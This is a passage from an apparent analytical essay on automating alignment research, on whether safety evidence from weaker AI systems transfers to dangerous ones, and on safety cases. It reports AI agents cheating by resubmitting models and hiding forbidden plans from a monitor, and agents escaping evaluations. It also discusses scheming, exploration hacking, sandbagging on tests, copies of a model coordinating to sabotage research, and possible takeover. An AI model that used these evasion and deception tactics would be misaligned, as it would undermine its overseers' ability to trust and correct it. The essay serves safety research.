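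The side effects were also larger than the summary suggests. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly harmed general ability, but their tests had only 200 to 300 questions each, too few to rule out drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. No single drop is statistically significant, but if the training had no effect and the cases were independent, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about 1 in 1,000.

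The researchers first published the study on Anthropic's blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later paper drops "reliably" from the title and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. In the results and conclusion, the researchers also added "largely" to their claim that the methods preserve ability. The narrower title describes the evidence better, because people had to identify each failure and build ways to measure it before the agents could work on it.

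Cheating was less common than one might have expected after the April study. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted the same model hoping to get a better score by chance, and in eight it had tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, so a low rate of detected cheating is weak evidence about agents that try harder to avoid it.

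In another experiment, closer to the scheme itself, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set contained about 2,400 examples, far fewer than developers normally use. It closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

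I think this result is impressive but easy to read too much into. The 65% comes from the same Petri audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve on, and it is the best of more than 50 attempts. The audit covers ten failures, while Anthropic's own training has to deal with many more. The early version had already received some training on alignment-relevant data. The two models scored 156 and 158 on the researchers' capability index, so a model of nearly equal ability was doing the work.

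### Why one method transferred and another didn't

The gain disappeared on Sonnet 4 in April but persisted on larger models in August, probably in part because the agents searched differently. In April they optimised for one dataset and one pair of models. In August they had to improve several benchmarks at once, and the researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to test on larger models. Chen and colleagues also had agents optimise for only one benchmark, and the result did not generalise. This supports the explanation, although they did not rerun the April study with more datasets.

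The methods also differed. The method tried on Sonnet 4 required the model to rate some answers clearly better than others before training, and Sonnet 4 did not do so on the production data. The August agents mostly refined published techniques. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of their attempts trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. It is less surprising that a known technique works on another model.

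The August transfer also involved a smaller change than the April trial. It went from a 7-billion-parameter model to one 4.7 times as large, which is still only about 33 billion parameters, and the researchers tested for the same failures. The April trial used a commercial model, different data and different training software. It tested one idea once, so we can't infer from it how often such methods fail at production scale.

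Sonnet 5 developed its training data for Opus 4.8 by testing the data on Opus 4.8 itself, so this work doesn't show whether such data would transfer from one model to another. Developers can do the same with a real successor once an early version exists, as long as they can measure its failures. If they can't, they have to rely on transfer.

### Research without a score

The April and August studies both gave the agents a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions with no such number. The questions came from two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how a language model's possible personas are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it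 was built for. The researchers gave each question to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, the model used in Anthropic's August study, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the collaborators the researchers surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but this did not happen.

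The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own initial ones. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped them when the first results were poor, and presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would work. The author who graded that paper called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

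Lack of time was not the cause. One agent planned about 42 hours of open-ended exploration but committed to an approach after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents could also consult AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the authors later pointed out. A reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The research agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they should have changed the experiments. Giving the reviewer the power to stop a project might fix this, but both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

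Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They also found no significant cheating, and the agents tended to drop attractive claims that didn't hold up. The study therefore gives some support for relying on such agents to help run experiments honestly, but not for handing them the fourth subtask.

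### The subtasks that people judge badly

All this concerns what agents can do now, and they will probably improve. Bowkis and colleagues make an argument that would still apply to more capable agents. They set aside deliberate sabotage of the research and argue that even agents with no hidden objective could convince people that a dangerous model is safe.

A full trial of a very capable system would be dangerous, so researchers have to measure something else, such as honesty in tests or signals inside the network, and judge how relevant it is. People often get such judgments wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Science usually recovers from errors like this because someone eventually runs an experiment that exposes them. In alignment, researchers may discover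 that their assessment was too optimistic only after deploying a misaligned system.

Human alignment researchers make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues think they will be harder to catch when AI agents do the research. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice, just as optimizing against a reward model finds the reward model's errors. Reviewers won't think to look for some mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the tested model that it is being tested. Reviewers will also have far more to read, and may eventually face arguments that no person can follow.

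Developers can't train these errors away by collecting more human ratings, because the ratings contain the same errors. They could train agents on a similar task with known answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the agents become good at designing a test that reveals whether a model is honest. To confirm that this had worked, someone would have to recognise a good test. Developers could also use scalable oversight to break that judgement into smaller ones, but some of these would still be fuzzy, and someone would have to combine the answers.

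That last step is hard because the answers are related. Suppose Agent N writes ten papers, each concluding that Agent N+1 is safe. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if all ten share an assumption, such as a theory of how language models come to behave as they do, the papers are much weaker evidence than they seem.

Suppose, for illustration, that each paper has a 0.8 probability of being favourable if the model is safe and 0.4 if it is not. One favourable paper then has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the papers are independent, ten favourable papers have a combined ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which would raise the probability that the model is safe from 0.5 to 0.999.

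Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that if it is false, each paper is favourable with probability 0.8 whether or not the model is safe. Ten favourable papers then have probability 0.8¹⁰ if the model is safe. If it is unsafe, they have probability 0.7 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.3 × 0.8¹⁰. The ratio is

0.8¹⁰ / (0.7 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.3 × 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 3.3,

and the probability that the model is safe rises from 0.5 only to 0.77.

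| Favourable papers | Ratio if independent | Ratio with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.3 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 3.3 |

However many papers the agents write, the ratio can't exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and the first five papers provide nearly all the evidence. Research that halved the chance that the assumption is false would double that limit. Having agents write many more papers therefore helps much less than one might hope, unless some of those papers test the assumption that the others rely on.

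In this example, we know about the assumption and have a probability for it. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about assumptions nobody has noticed. Copies of one model seem especially likely to share these because they were trained on the same data.

### What supporters reply

Leike, who co-wrote the April study, thinks the goal is more modest than critics suppose. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he says people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligent system themselves. He says they will be able to read and understand what the model does because it will be working in their own field at about their own level. He also argues that if people could eventually have solved the whole problem, the model could too.

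Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), gives a similar argument in more detail. He uses the term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for AI systems that can safely do all of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence could build the MVP first and then have much faster help with the remaining work. People may also be able to build an alignment MVP even if they could never have aligned a superintelligence on their own.

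This is a good argument for making automated research an intermediate goal, but it does not show that people would know when they had reached it. Carlsmith recognises this problem and notes that human experts disagree about which existing alignment research is any good. People assessing a colleague's work usually have reason to believe the colleague is honestly trying to get it right. They may have less reason to believe this about an AI system.

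Leike also replies that much alignment research is already measurable. PGR measures progress on weak-to-strong training, and automated audits like Petri roughly measure how well production models behave. He reports that fairly simple training changes improved Anthropic's models a good deal on such audits during 2025. Both Anthropic studies support his view of what agents can do once they have a measure, but they don't show that the measures will still be good for more capable models. Leike says his colleagues made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite working on them for much of the year.

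He doubts that this is fatal, because agents might make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas, keeping the interesting results and replicating those several times. Anthropic makes the same suggestion about its April study. Replication protects against results that are due to luck, but not against a misjudgement that every copy of the model shares. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 findings are important, and that a filter keeps 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It keeps 9 important findings and about 50 others. If a second check has the same error rates and is independent of the first, about 8 important findings and 2 or 3 others survive. If it makes the same mistakes as the first, it removes none of the 50.

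A commenter on Leike's essay made this objection and added that fuzzy judgements are not confined to a few steps that people could check by hand. An agent writing ordinary research code decides what to plot, which patterns to mention and what to leave out. A decision that takes a minute can determine whether months of work are worth anything, as the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study showed when they chose their datasets. Decisions based on taste can therefore matter a lot even if Leike is right, as he may well be, that they take up only a small part of his team's time.

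Carlsmith's proposal to automate empirical alignment research before conceptual research seems to me the best answer. Empirical research looks much like ordinary science, which people have a decent record of evaluating, while conceptual research can be assessed only by thinking about it. He would direct much of the empirical work at better ways of evaluating the conceptual work, including scalable oversight, ways of detecting scheming, and the study of how training generalises. He also notes that developers need to evaluate AI work in many other fields, so a lot of money will go into solving the problem. He concedes that the solutions may come too late, and that mistakes in other fields may matter less.

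Anthropic chose the weak-to-strong problem with a version of this in mind. If agents found a method that worked across many subjects, developers could use it to train better judges of fuzzy research. The scores of 0.94 and 0.47 on new datasets are a start toward such a method, but the only reported trial on a production model, Sonnet 4, showed a gain no larger than the noise. Carlsmith's plan also needs someone to decide that the new evaluation methods are good enough to rely on, which is again a judgement about relevance.

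Bowkis and colleagues broadly accept that agents may help, and they suggest ways to test the unproven subtasks. One is to test an agent on research that people finished after its training data ended, so that the answers exist but the agent has never seen them. Another is to see how well agents forecast sets of related events, which would show whether they can combine evidence that isn't independent. Researchers could give an agent whose training data predates the result everything that Wen and colleagues knew before their last trial, and ask whether the method would help Sonnet 4. They would learn more about the fifth subtask from a few hundred such questions, each with a known answer, than from another high PGR.

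## Whether evidence from weaker systems reaches dangerous ones

Researchers can safely run experiments like these only on systems that would do limited harm if misaligned. Some critics conclude that no number of successes on safe systems can settle whether a scheme will work on a dangerous one.

### The first critical try

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known argument that developers must align a dangerously capable system on the "first critical try". Science normally advances by failing and trying again, and he thinks people could work out how to align a superintelligent system if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he expects a misaligned system above some level of ability to kill everyone, so although developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand, nobody would be left to learn from a strong system's first failure.

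Developers also can't train a dangerous system by letting it act, seeing whether it kills its operators, and adjusting the weights. They have to train it while it is too weak to do serious harm and hope that the good behaviour lasts.

Having only one try does not make failure likely. NASA landed people on the Moon on the first attempt, largely because earlier missions had rehearsed most of the journey. So the argument also needs the premise that some of the worst problems will not appear in weaker systems. Yudkowsky's clearest example is a system that has a real opportunity to overpower its developers. Weaker systems never have that opportunity, so nobody can observe what they would do with it.

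He also considers a system that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. If we know nothing about the order in which problems arise, our best guess is that this one comes somewhere in the middle, so about half of the problems of superintelligence would appear only after deception has. Engineering does have examples of problems that appear only in later systems. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and in 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam vehicle, which he is said to have driven into a wall because it had no brakes. Pumps don't need brakes, so seventy years of experience with them could not have revealed this problem.

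Researchers can try to produce the problems of future models in current ones, for example by training a small model to deceive. Yudkowsky agrees that this helps if they foresee every important problem, reproduce it in the right form and find a solution that still works when the problem arises in a dangerous model. He doubts that they will manage all of this.

His premise would look weaker if each new generation of models failed in ways that had appeared, in milder form, in the previous one. The evidence so far is mixed. Researchers have already caught models acting covertly, so at least a mild form of deception appeared early enough to study. But researchers working only with GPT-4o could not have observed agents breaking out of an evaluation.

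Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A critical essay from the same year, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, summarises it as follows. Developers will train AI systems on tasks that are easy to grade, in situations where the systems can't cause a disaster. Much more capable systems will have options that never came up in training, such as replacing people with puppets that praise them. Training can't have discouraged this, because no system could have done it during training.

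### Why abilities might carry over better than alignment

Soares worries that capabilities may generalise further than alignment, leaving a system competent in unfamiliar situations where it no longer behaves well. If its abilities also broke down in those situations, it would be misaligned but also incompetent.

One reason is that, as MIRI's defenders pointed out, training penalises bad reasoning more reliably than wrong preferences. Even a badly designed task tends to improve a model's abilities. A model trained on history textbooks instead of chemistry ones still becomes more knowledgeable, but if raters reward flattery when the developers wanted honesty, the model learns to flatter.

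Capable systems also correct their own factual errors. If a model has learned a wrong rule about steel beams, the bridge it designs will collapse in a simulation, and it will have reason to find the mistake whatever its goals are. Suppose the model has also learned to value users' dependence on it as well as their welfare. It may notice this, but nothing it designs will fail as a result, and it will use its existing values to decide whether to change. A strong wish to have the values its developers intended would solve this problem, but the developers would first have to train that wish into it.

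The argument therefore assumes that, although failed predictions correct a system's beliefs, nothing similar pulls its values back towards what its developers intended. Researchers could test this by training a model further on abilities alone, giving it new tools, and measuring its competence and conduct in unfamiliar situations. If its conduct held up as well as its competence over several rounds, that would count against Soares's claim.

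Existing evidence is mixed. The essay notes that models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also follow them in other languages and in programming. The book's defenders reply that safeguards have failed as soon as a user switched to Portuguese. Both observations can be correct, since a model may learn to be helpful more broadly than it learns when to refuse. GPT-6.1 Astra got better at finishing complex tasks and worse at staying within its authorised scope. This fits Soares's claim, but it is a single case, and OpenAI noticed the problem in testing.

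Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who reproduced, but people later invented contraception. The essay replies that most people still want children, usually their own genetic children, even though contraception makes it easy not to have any. So some of what selection favoured survived an enormous change in circumstances. The comparison seems too loose to support much confidence on either side.

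### Ruthenis's two classes of system

Thane Ruthenis made a more sweeping argument in 2023, in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*. He argues that the traditional fears concern systems that, like people, model the world, pursue goals in it and can plot in private, while language models are whatever current training methods happen to produce. People call both AI, but Ruthenis thinks it would take strong evidence, which nobody has, to show that they work alike. He compares studying language models to learn about AGI with studying gorilla brains to win moral philosophy debates against humans.

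Optimists at the time argued that language models contain no hidden planner and that training would not create one. Ruthenis agreed, but thought that a system without such a planner could not be generally intelligent in the way people are. On this view, language models are safe and limited for the same reason, so anyone who overcomes the limit by giving them a planner will also make them unsafe.

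His main fear was that nobody would notice when the reason for believing a system safe no longer held. An engineer might correctly conclude that language models are safe, then change the design slightly to overcome a limitation. The change removes the reason for that conclusion, but the engineer still thinks of the system as a language model and believes it is safe.

The argument requires that the same feature explains both the models' safety and their limits, and Ruthenis made predictions that could test this. He said developers could make language models a thousand times larger with the training methods of the time without the models gaining agency, and that such models would not invent whole new scientific fields on their own. A language model that began to pursue long-term goals just because it was larger would count against him, as would a system that revolutionised research but could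 not plot.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt is a researcher at Redwood Research, which studies how to use untrusted AI systems safely. He raised two objections to *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* in the discussion below it.

Greenblatt first pointed out that systems need not be far beyond human ability to be extremely useful. Aligned systems as smart as people, but a hundred times faster and cheap to run, could do more alignment work in a year than the field had done in its history. Today's evidence would then have to apply only to systems near human level, as with Carlsmith's alignment MVP. Greenblatt still expected such systems to pose substantial risks of misalignment.

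His second objection concerned where a model plans. A language model produces each small piece of text in one run through its network, called a forward pass. A model too weak to plot within a single forward pass could still be a powerful agent, because it can write out its reasoning and read it back. If it could not hide plans in that text, people could monitor its plans, and most stories about a secretly scheming AI system would not apply. Greenblatt gave about a 15% chance that AI would automate research and development while still this weak within a forward pass. One commenter thought the chance was much higher, because the designs that are cheapest to train do little sequential reasoning in each pass.

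Another commenter was less hopeful, because training on task outcomes can reward a model for leaving things out of its written reasoning, and engineers were already working on designs that pass information forward without putting it into words.

Greenblatt also thought "nearly no data" was an overstatement. He agreed that the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots is little evidence of whether more powerful systems will be catastrophically misaligned. But he thought researchers could learn a good deal from careful experiments on model organisms, which are models they train to have a particular fault so that they can study it.

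Ruthenis conceded that the title might not have been accurate. He narrowed his claim to the point that the computations inside current models may not include everything important in a general intelligence's thinking, so we have little evidence that it would share their limitations. He agreed that current models provide some data about how training shapes a system. Greenblatt found this reasonable.

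The narrower claim is much easier to defend, and it affects some demonstrations more than others. The argument that future systems won't scheme because language models don't depends on a limitation carrying over, which Ruthenis disputes. He accepts, however, that present models can inform claims about training, such as the claim that a certain kind of reward tends to produce cheating.

### What the agents of 2026 change

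When Ruthenis wrote, attempts to turn language models into agents mostly failed. He mentioned AutoGPT, an early program that had a model set itself tasks and work through them. He expected this approach to need so much computing power that researchers would find a better design first, though he said he wouldn't be "totally flabbergasted" if a clever version worked.

By 2026 a version of it did work. Kirgis and colleagues' agents carried out whole research projects, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. These agents were still built on language models, but developers had also added a great deal of reinforcement learning on long tasks, so size alone did not produce the change. The agents don't refute Ruthenis, because his prediction assumed that training methods would stay the same. He could even cite them as an example of what he feared, a series of modest changes after which people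 still called the systems language models, although the reasons for thinking them safe had weakened.

They do make his argument less useful against present evidence. If the agents of 2026 are in or near the dangerous class, experiments on them are informative about that class. Anyone who wants to dismiss those experiments too has to name another difference. The best candidate is secret planning, since these agents still do much of their reasoning in text that people can read. But GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models, which also counts against the hope behind Greenblatt's second objection. Ruthenis's criticism still applies to a test of whether GPT-4 can answer ethical questions, but it applies less to a test of how a current agent behaves when its task is impossible.

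An agent that breaks out of a test may only be pursuing the task it was given, so the escape does not show that it has lasting goals of its own. A sceptical reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, objected that they never establish that a capable AI system must come to want things. The reviewer later added a note about an Anthropic experiment that suggested this might be starting to happen. Models graded transcripts positively about 74% of the time when told that a negative judgement would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, but only 3% of the time when a positive judgement would do so. The models evidently let the consequences for someone else affect their verdicts, which is some evidence of a preference about outcomes. However, reluctance to punish is very different from pursuing a plan for months.

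People's later statements don't divide neatly by their earlier positions. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post in Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, reports that Ruthenis found the first two parts of the book weak and the third strong. Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris called the first two parts the best available explanation of the basic risk for general readers, but would tell people to skip the third. He also thought that the world would change in important ways before anyone built superintelligence, and that these changes might affect whether everyone would probably die.

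### The case for gradual progress

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks the book passes too quickly over the period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. During that period, people could use very large amounts of AI labour to help align each new generation, and would learn much more about what the first superintelligent systems will be like. He would replace the question "can humans align a superintelligence?" with a series of questions, starting with whether people can align or control a system slightly below human level, and then whether they and that system can together align the next one.

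Whether evidence from weaker systems carries over to dangerous ones depends on how quickly successive models improve. MacAskill's best guess is that when AI fully automates AI research, each year will bring three to five years' worth of progress at the current rate. He gives a 10–20% chance to much larger accelerations. A jump across several levels of ability within a few weeks, with no time to test the systems in between, would be strong evidence against his view.

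Defenders of the book answer that its argument does not need a sudden jump. They say slower progress would help only as much as having ten years instead of one would have helped an alchemist make gold. They also call present alignment work insufficient rather than irrelevant. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that alignment work will be insufficient when it includes work that AI systems have not yet done. His question is fair, because "insufficient" is a claim about the total amount of progress, and Yudkowsky's premise that some problems appear late doesn't establish how many will remain by then or how hard they will be.

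A related argument comes from experience with neural networks. Engineers can usually try a method on small models, then on a range of larger ones, and most methods that work across the whole range keep working a little beyond it. Engineers would lose that advantage if alignment needed a completely different method at large scale that could not be tested at small or medium scale, but nobody has shown that alignment needs such a method.

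However, results vary widely in how consistently they hold across scales. The loss follows a smooth curve over a huge range, but inoculation midtraining gave uneven results at three model sizes when the researchers kept its settings fixed. Other things also change besides size. A method that relies on people checking a model's plans could work at every size tested and then fail when models start producing plans that people cannot check. The argument is strongest when engineers know what a method depends on and can see that it is still present at the next scale.

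### What human-like concepts would secure

Carlsmith considers what follows if AI systems share many of our concepts. Natural selection could not make early humans care about genetic fitness directly, because they had no concept of it. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and harm from human text before alignment training begins, so that training has suitable concepts to attach motives to. This difference weakens the comparison with evolution and makes it less likely that a system will end up with completely alien aims.

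Being human-like does not make a system safe. People have human concepts and motives, and most of us would not trust a person with unlimited power. A human-like system might also resent being under constant observation and having developers retrain it at will, as many people would. And a system can have a concept without acting on it. For example, models have already cheated after being told not to.

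But Carlsmith also thinks that safety may need less than critics assume. A system with strange motives will behave strangely on some unfamiliar inputs, but this leads to catastrophe only if some of those inputs actually occur and the system responds to them by seeking power. Yudkowsky's older arguments were about a system that takes over the world and optimises it completely, in which case a small error in its values could ruin everything. Carlsmith would have developers build systems that follow instructions and accept correction. He has seen no comparable argument that a small error in these systems would be ruinous, though he accepts that a system searching intensely for ways around a rule might find some.

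He agrees that there will be a first time when a system could succeed in taking over, if developers ever let things get that far. But "could" may mean a 5% chance of success with serious consequences for failing, and a system with only a mild interest in power might not attempt it. He also separates two changes that the book tends to treat as one: giving a system new options and making it more capable. If you knew a person well, you might reasonably trust them with a more important job, but you would be less confident if they started it on the same day they took a mind-altering drug. Developers could likewise test a system thoroughly at a fixed level of ability before giving it more power.

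This would make the last step before danger considerably smaller, but it requires trustworthy test results. A scheming system would try to behave in tests as its developers hoped, so Carlsmith thinks developers must rule out scheming by some other means before they rely on studies of how a system's behaviour generalises.

### Crossing the gap in small steps

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* offers the most concrete proposal for getting from safe systems to dangerous ones. Developers would first train agents that reliably follow instructions on research tasks that take a human expert 12 months. They would then ask these agents to build a system that can be trusted with 24-month tasks, ask that system to build the next, and so on, so that no system has to align one much smarter than itself.

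Weaker agents could supervise a stronger one in two ways. Many 12-month agents could together grade one 24-month task. Or they could collect hard forecasting questions from the historical record and withhold the answers from the agent in training. They could then grade its forecasts even if they couldn't answer the questions themselves.

Suppose there are ten steps, and at each one alignment carries over to the next system with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The whole chain then holds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Smaller steps do not help by themselves, since twenty steps with half the risk each give 0.975²⁰, which is also about 60%. The essay responds to the objection that a stepwise approach only divides one large leap into many small ones by arguing that the labour available for oversight grows along with the systems' abilities. The advantage therefore has to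 come from what people and AI systems do between steps.

Suppose they check each new system, catch 80% of failures and correct them. The chance of an uncaught failure falls from 5% to 1% per step, and the chain holds about 90% of the time. The table shows how this changes under less favourable assumptions. All the figures are invented.

| Assumption | Chance that all ten steps hold |
|---|---|
| No checks | 60% |
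| Checks catch 80% of failures at every step | 90% |
| Catch rate falls evenly from 80% at the first step to 8% at the last | 75% |
| Catch rate stays at 80%, but there is also a 20% chance of a shared fault that no check can detect | 72% |

In the last row, the shared fault might be an ability to recognise tests, which each system passes on to its successor. More or better checks of the same kind can't raise the chance that the chain holds above 80%. Dependence between steps is not always harmful. If the 5% chance of failure at every step came from one common cause, the chain would hold 95% of the time even without checks. A shared fault is harmful when people leave it out of the 5% estimate because they based that estimate on the failures they could see.

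Fixing faults in weak systems can also make their safety record misleading. If people fix every fault they detect, the first failure they miss may occur in a much stronger system and do more damage. Fixing the early faults is still worthwhile, but a long run without incidents might mean only that the remaining faults are harder to see.

Critics of the proposal mostly attack its first step. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a merely human-level AI could not solve the alignment problem, and that one clever enough to solve it would be too dangerous to trust. The essay replies that the first agents need only follow instructions on year-long research tasks like those they trained on, and that a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher would not suddenly want to take over. But one commenter noted that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, where people can check the work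 automatically. If there is a 70% chance that the first agents are trustworthy enough, the 90% in the table falls to 63%.

Another critic doubted that the first step is as small as it looks. Useful year-long research probably requires general reasoning, and a system capable of that can also reason about why it is doing the research and what else it might do. It would then be considering options it had never considered in training, even though the task looked familiar from outside.

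The essay's author thought that the covert behaviour in a 2025 study of scheming was mostly rare and sometimes reflected unclear instructions. One of the study's researchers replied that they had carefully ruled out confusion in some of the tests, and that training had reduced the behaviour without eliminating it. Both agreed that current models do not scheme consistently. That is encouraging about the first step, but the remaining failures matter because a few checks are least likely to catch a system that schemes rarely.

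Later steps may also need new skills. Learning to stop a model from inventing facts does not obviously help stop it from flattering people, and an agent that is good at overseeing chatbots may be poor at judging whether a new drug is safe. Computer security gives some reason for pessimism. Programmers get better at fixing security holes, but new features keep creating more, and their number does not steadily fall to zero. In Engels and colleagues' games, working in stages helped only when catching a system was much easier than evading capture.

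The catch rate therefore matters more than the number of steps, and developers can partly measure it. At each step they could plant faults in the new system and count how many the previous generation finds, though this covers only the kinds of fault that somebody has thought to plant. A steady rate over several generations would be good evidence for the proposal, and a falling rate would be a reason to stop while the checks still worked.

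## How safety assessments use evidence from earlier models

A developer who has tested several generations of a model must decide whether to train or deploy the next one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to train or deploy, and suggests a safety case as one way to do this. A careful safety case also makes clear where the developer relies on results from an older or smaller model.

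### Claims, arguments and evidence

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard layout called "claims, arguments, evidence". The writer starts with one claim about the system, such as "this agent will not sabotage research", and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. This evidence may be a test result, a proof or a survey of experts. An argument links each claim to the smaller claims or evidence that support it.

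An argument by decomposition splits a claim into parts. Unless the parts logically imply the original claim, the writer has to add a side-claim that together they are enough to support it. An argument by substitution replaces a claim with one that is easier to support, with a side-claim that the replacement keeps what mattered in the original. The writer also lists defeaters, possible facts that would undermine the evidence, and explains how the developer has dealt with each one or why it is not a concern.

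Substitution is the natural way to use results from earlier models in a safety assessment. Suppose a company wants to claim that its new approval predictor wrongly approves fewer than 1% of harmful plans, but has thoroughly tested only last year's predictor. It can substitute the same claim about the old predictor, for which the evidence may be excellent. The argument then depends on the side-claim that the two predictors are alike in every respect that affects the result, and further testing of the old predictor does not support that side-claim. Possible defeaters are that the new predictor learned from different data, that the plans have become longer, or that the new predictor recognises the test. The diagram of the argument will look complete even if the writer leaves out the side-claim.

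### The debate sketch

Buhl, Pfau and two colleagues, all at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote the first detailed sketch of a safety case for alignment. Earlier sketches mostly argued that a system could not do serious harm, or that safeguards would contain it. A sketch sets out an argument a developer might one day make, so many of its details are hypothetical.

The system in the sketch is a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company, and the danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking results. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, it works for perhaps 12 hours, and it returns something like a research paper, after which they reset the datacentre. They train it through debate, using a version in which one debater divides its answer into subclaims and the other estimates how likely each subclaim is to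 be true. The sketch makes four main claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
2. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small during deployment.
4. In this setting, so few errors cannot add up to unacceptable harm.

The evidence for them comes from quite different places.

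| Claim | Theory | Experiments possible now | The deployed model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the game well | Proof that good strategies exist within realistic computing limits | Small models trained to avoid some strategies, used to test ways of catching this | Signs that training has levelled off and that the model is not avoiding strategies that would earn more |
| Good play means correct answers | Proof that the debate gives the same result as examining every argument | Trial debates that measure how often human judges are wrong | Tests of whether the AI system that stands in for the human judges could misrepresent them |
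| Errors stay rare | Limits on the harm done between rounds of retraining | None proposed | Continued training on debates about the agent's real work, with checks that developers set it up correctly |
| Rare errors are tolerable | Expert analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | None proposed | The error rate, and outside checks that the company follows its own procedure |

Experiments on present systems provide the most evidence about the human judges. Researchers can run debates about mathematics, where they know the answers, and count the judges' mistakes. But the results may not carry over to subjects without known answers, which Buhl and colleagues list as a defeater. They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case. They also restrict the agent to questions that don't involve value judgements, because human bias is probably less of a problem there.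 Whether people would approve of a plan for a city's power grid is largely a value judgement, so their argument doesn't cover the approval predictor.

The largest gap is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training never rewards them. For example, a debater might never use a particular counterargument, to keep people from learning of it. Finding that an older model didn't do this would not show that the new one doesn't, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. They left two boxes in their diagram blank, one for evidence supporting their hunch that exploration hacking is the main way training could go wrong, and one for evidence that small changes in the debaters' probabilities would not change the answer. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

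The fourth claim depends on a calculation. As an invented example, suppose that the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, that 0.1% of its actions are bad, and that sabotage takes ten bad actions in the same run. If bad actions occur at random, about one run in 9 million will contain ten or more. With an error rate of 1%, the chance rises to about 54%. But an agent that could choose when to misbehave could take ten bad actions in one run out of ten, behave perfectly in the rest, and still average 0.1%. So a low average error rate, which is what a test usually measures, does not by itself show that sabotage is unlikely. Buhl and colleagues would use a probability distribution for the error rate, and rely on the resets to stop runs from coordinating. They acknowledge that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating.

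The last two claims fail wherever a single action can do great harm, because retraining the agent after a mistake comes too late. Buhl and colleagues accept that the argument therefore probably doesn't work for the most dangerous systems. They hope a developer could use it for an earlier system, which would then help with alignment research.

### What OpenAI relies on

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, partly because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. This new complexity is also a reason to doubt that evidence from one level will hold at the next.

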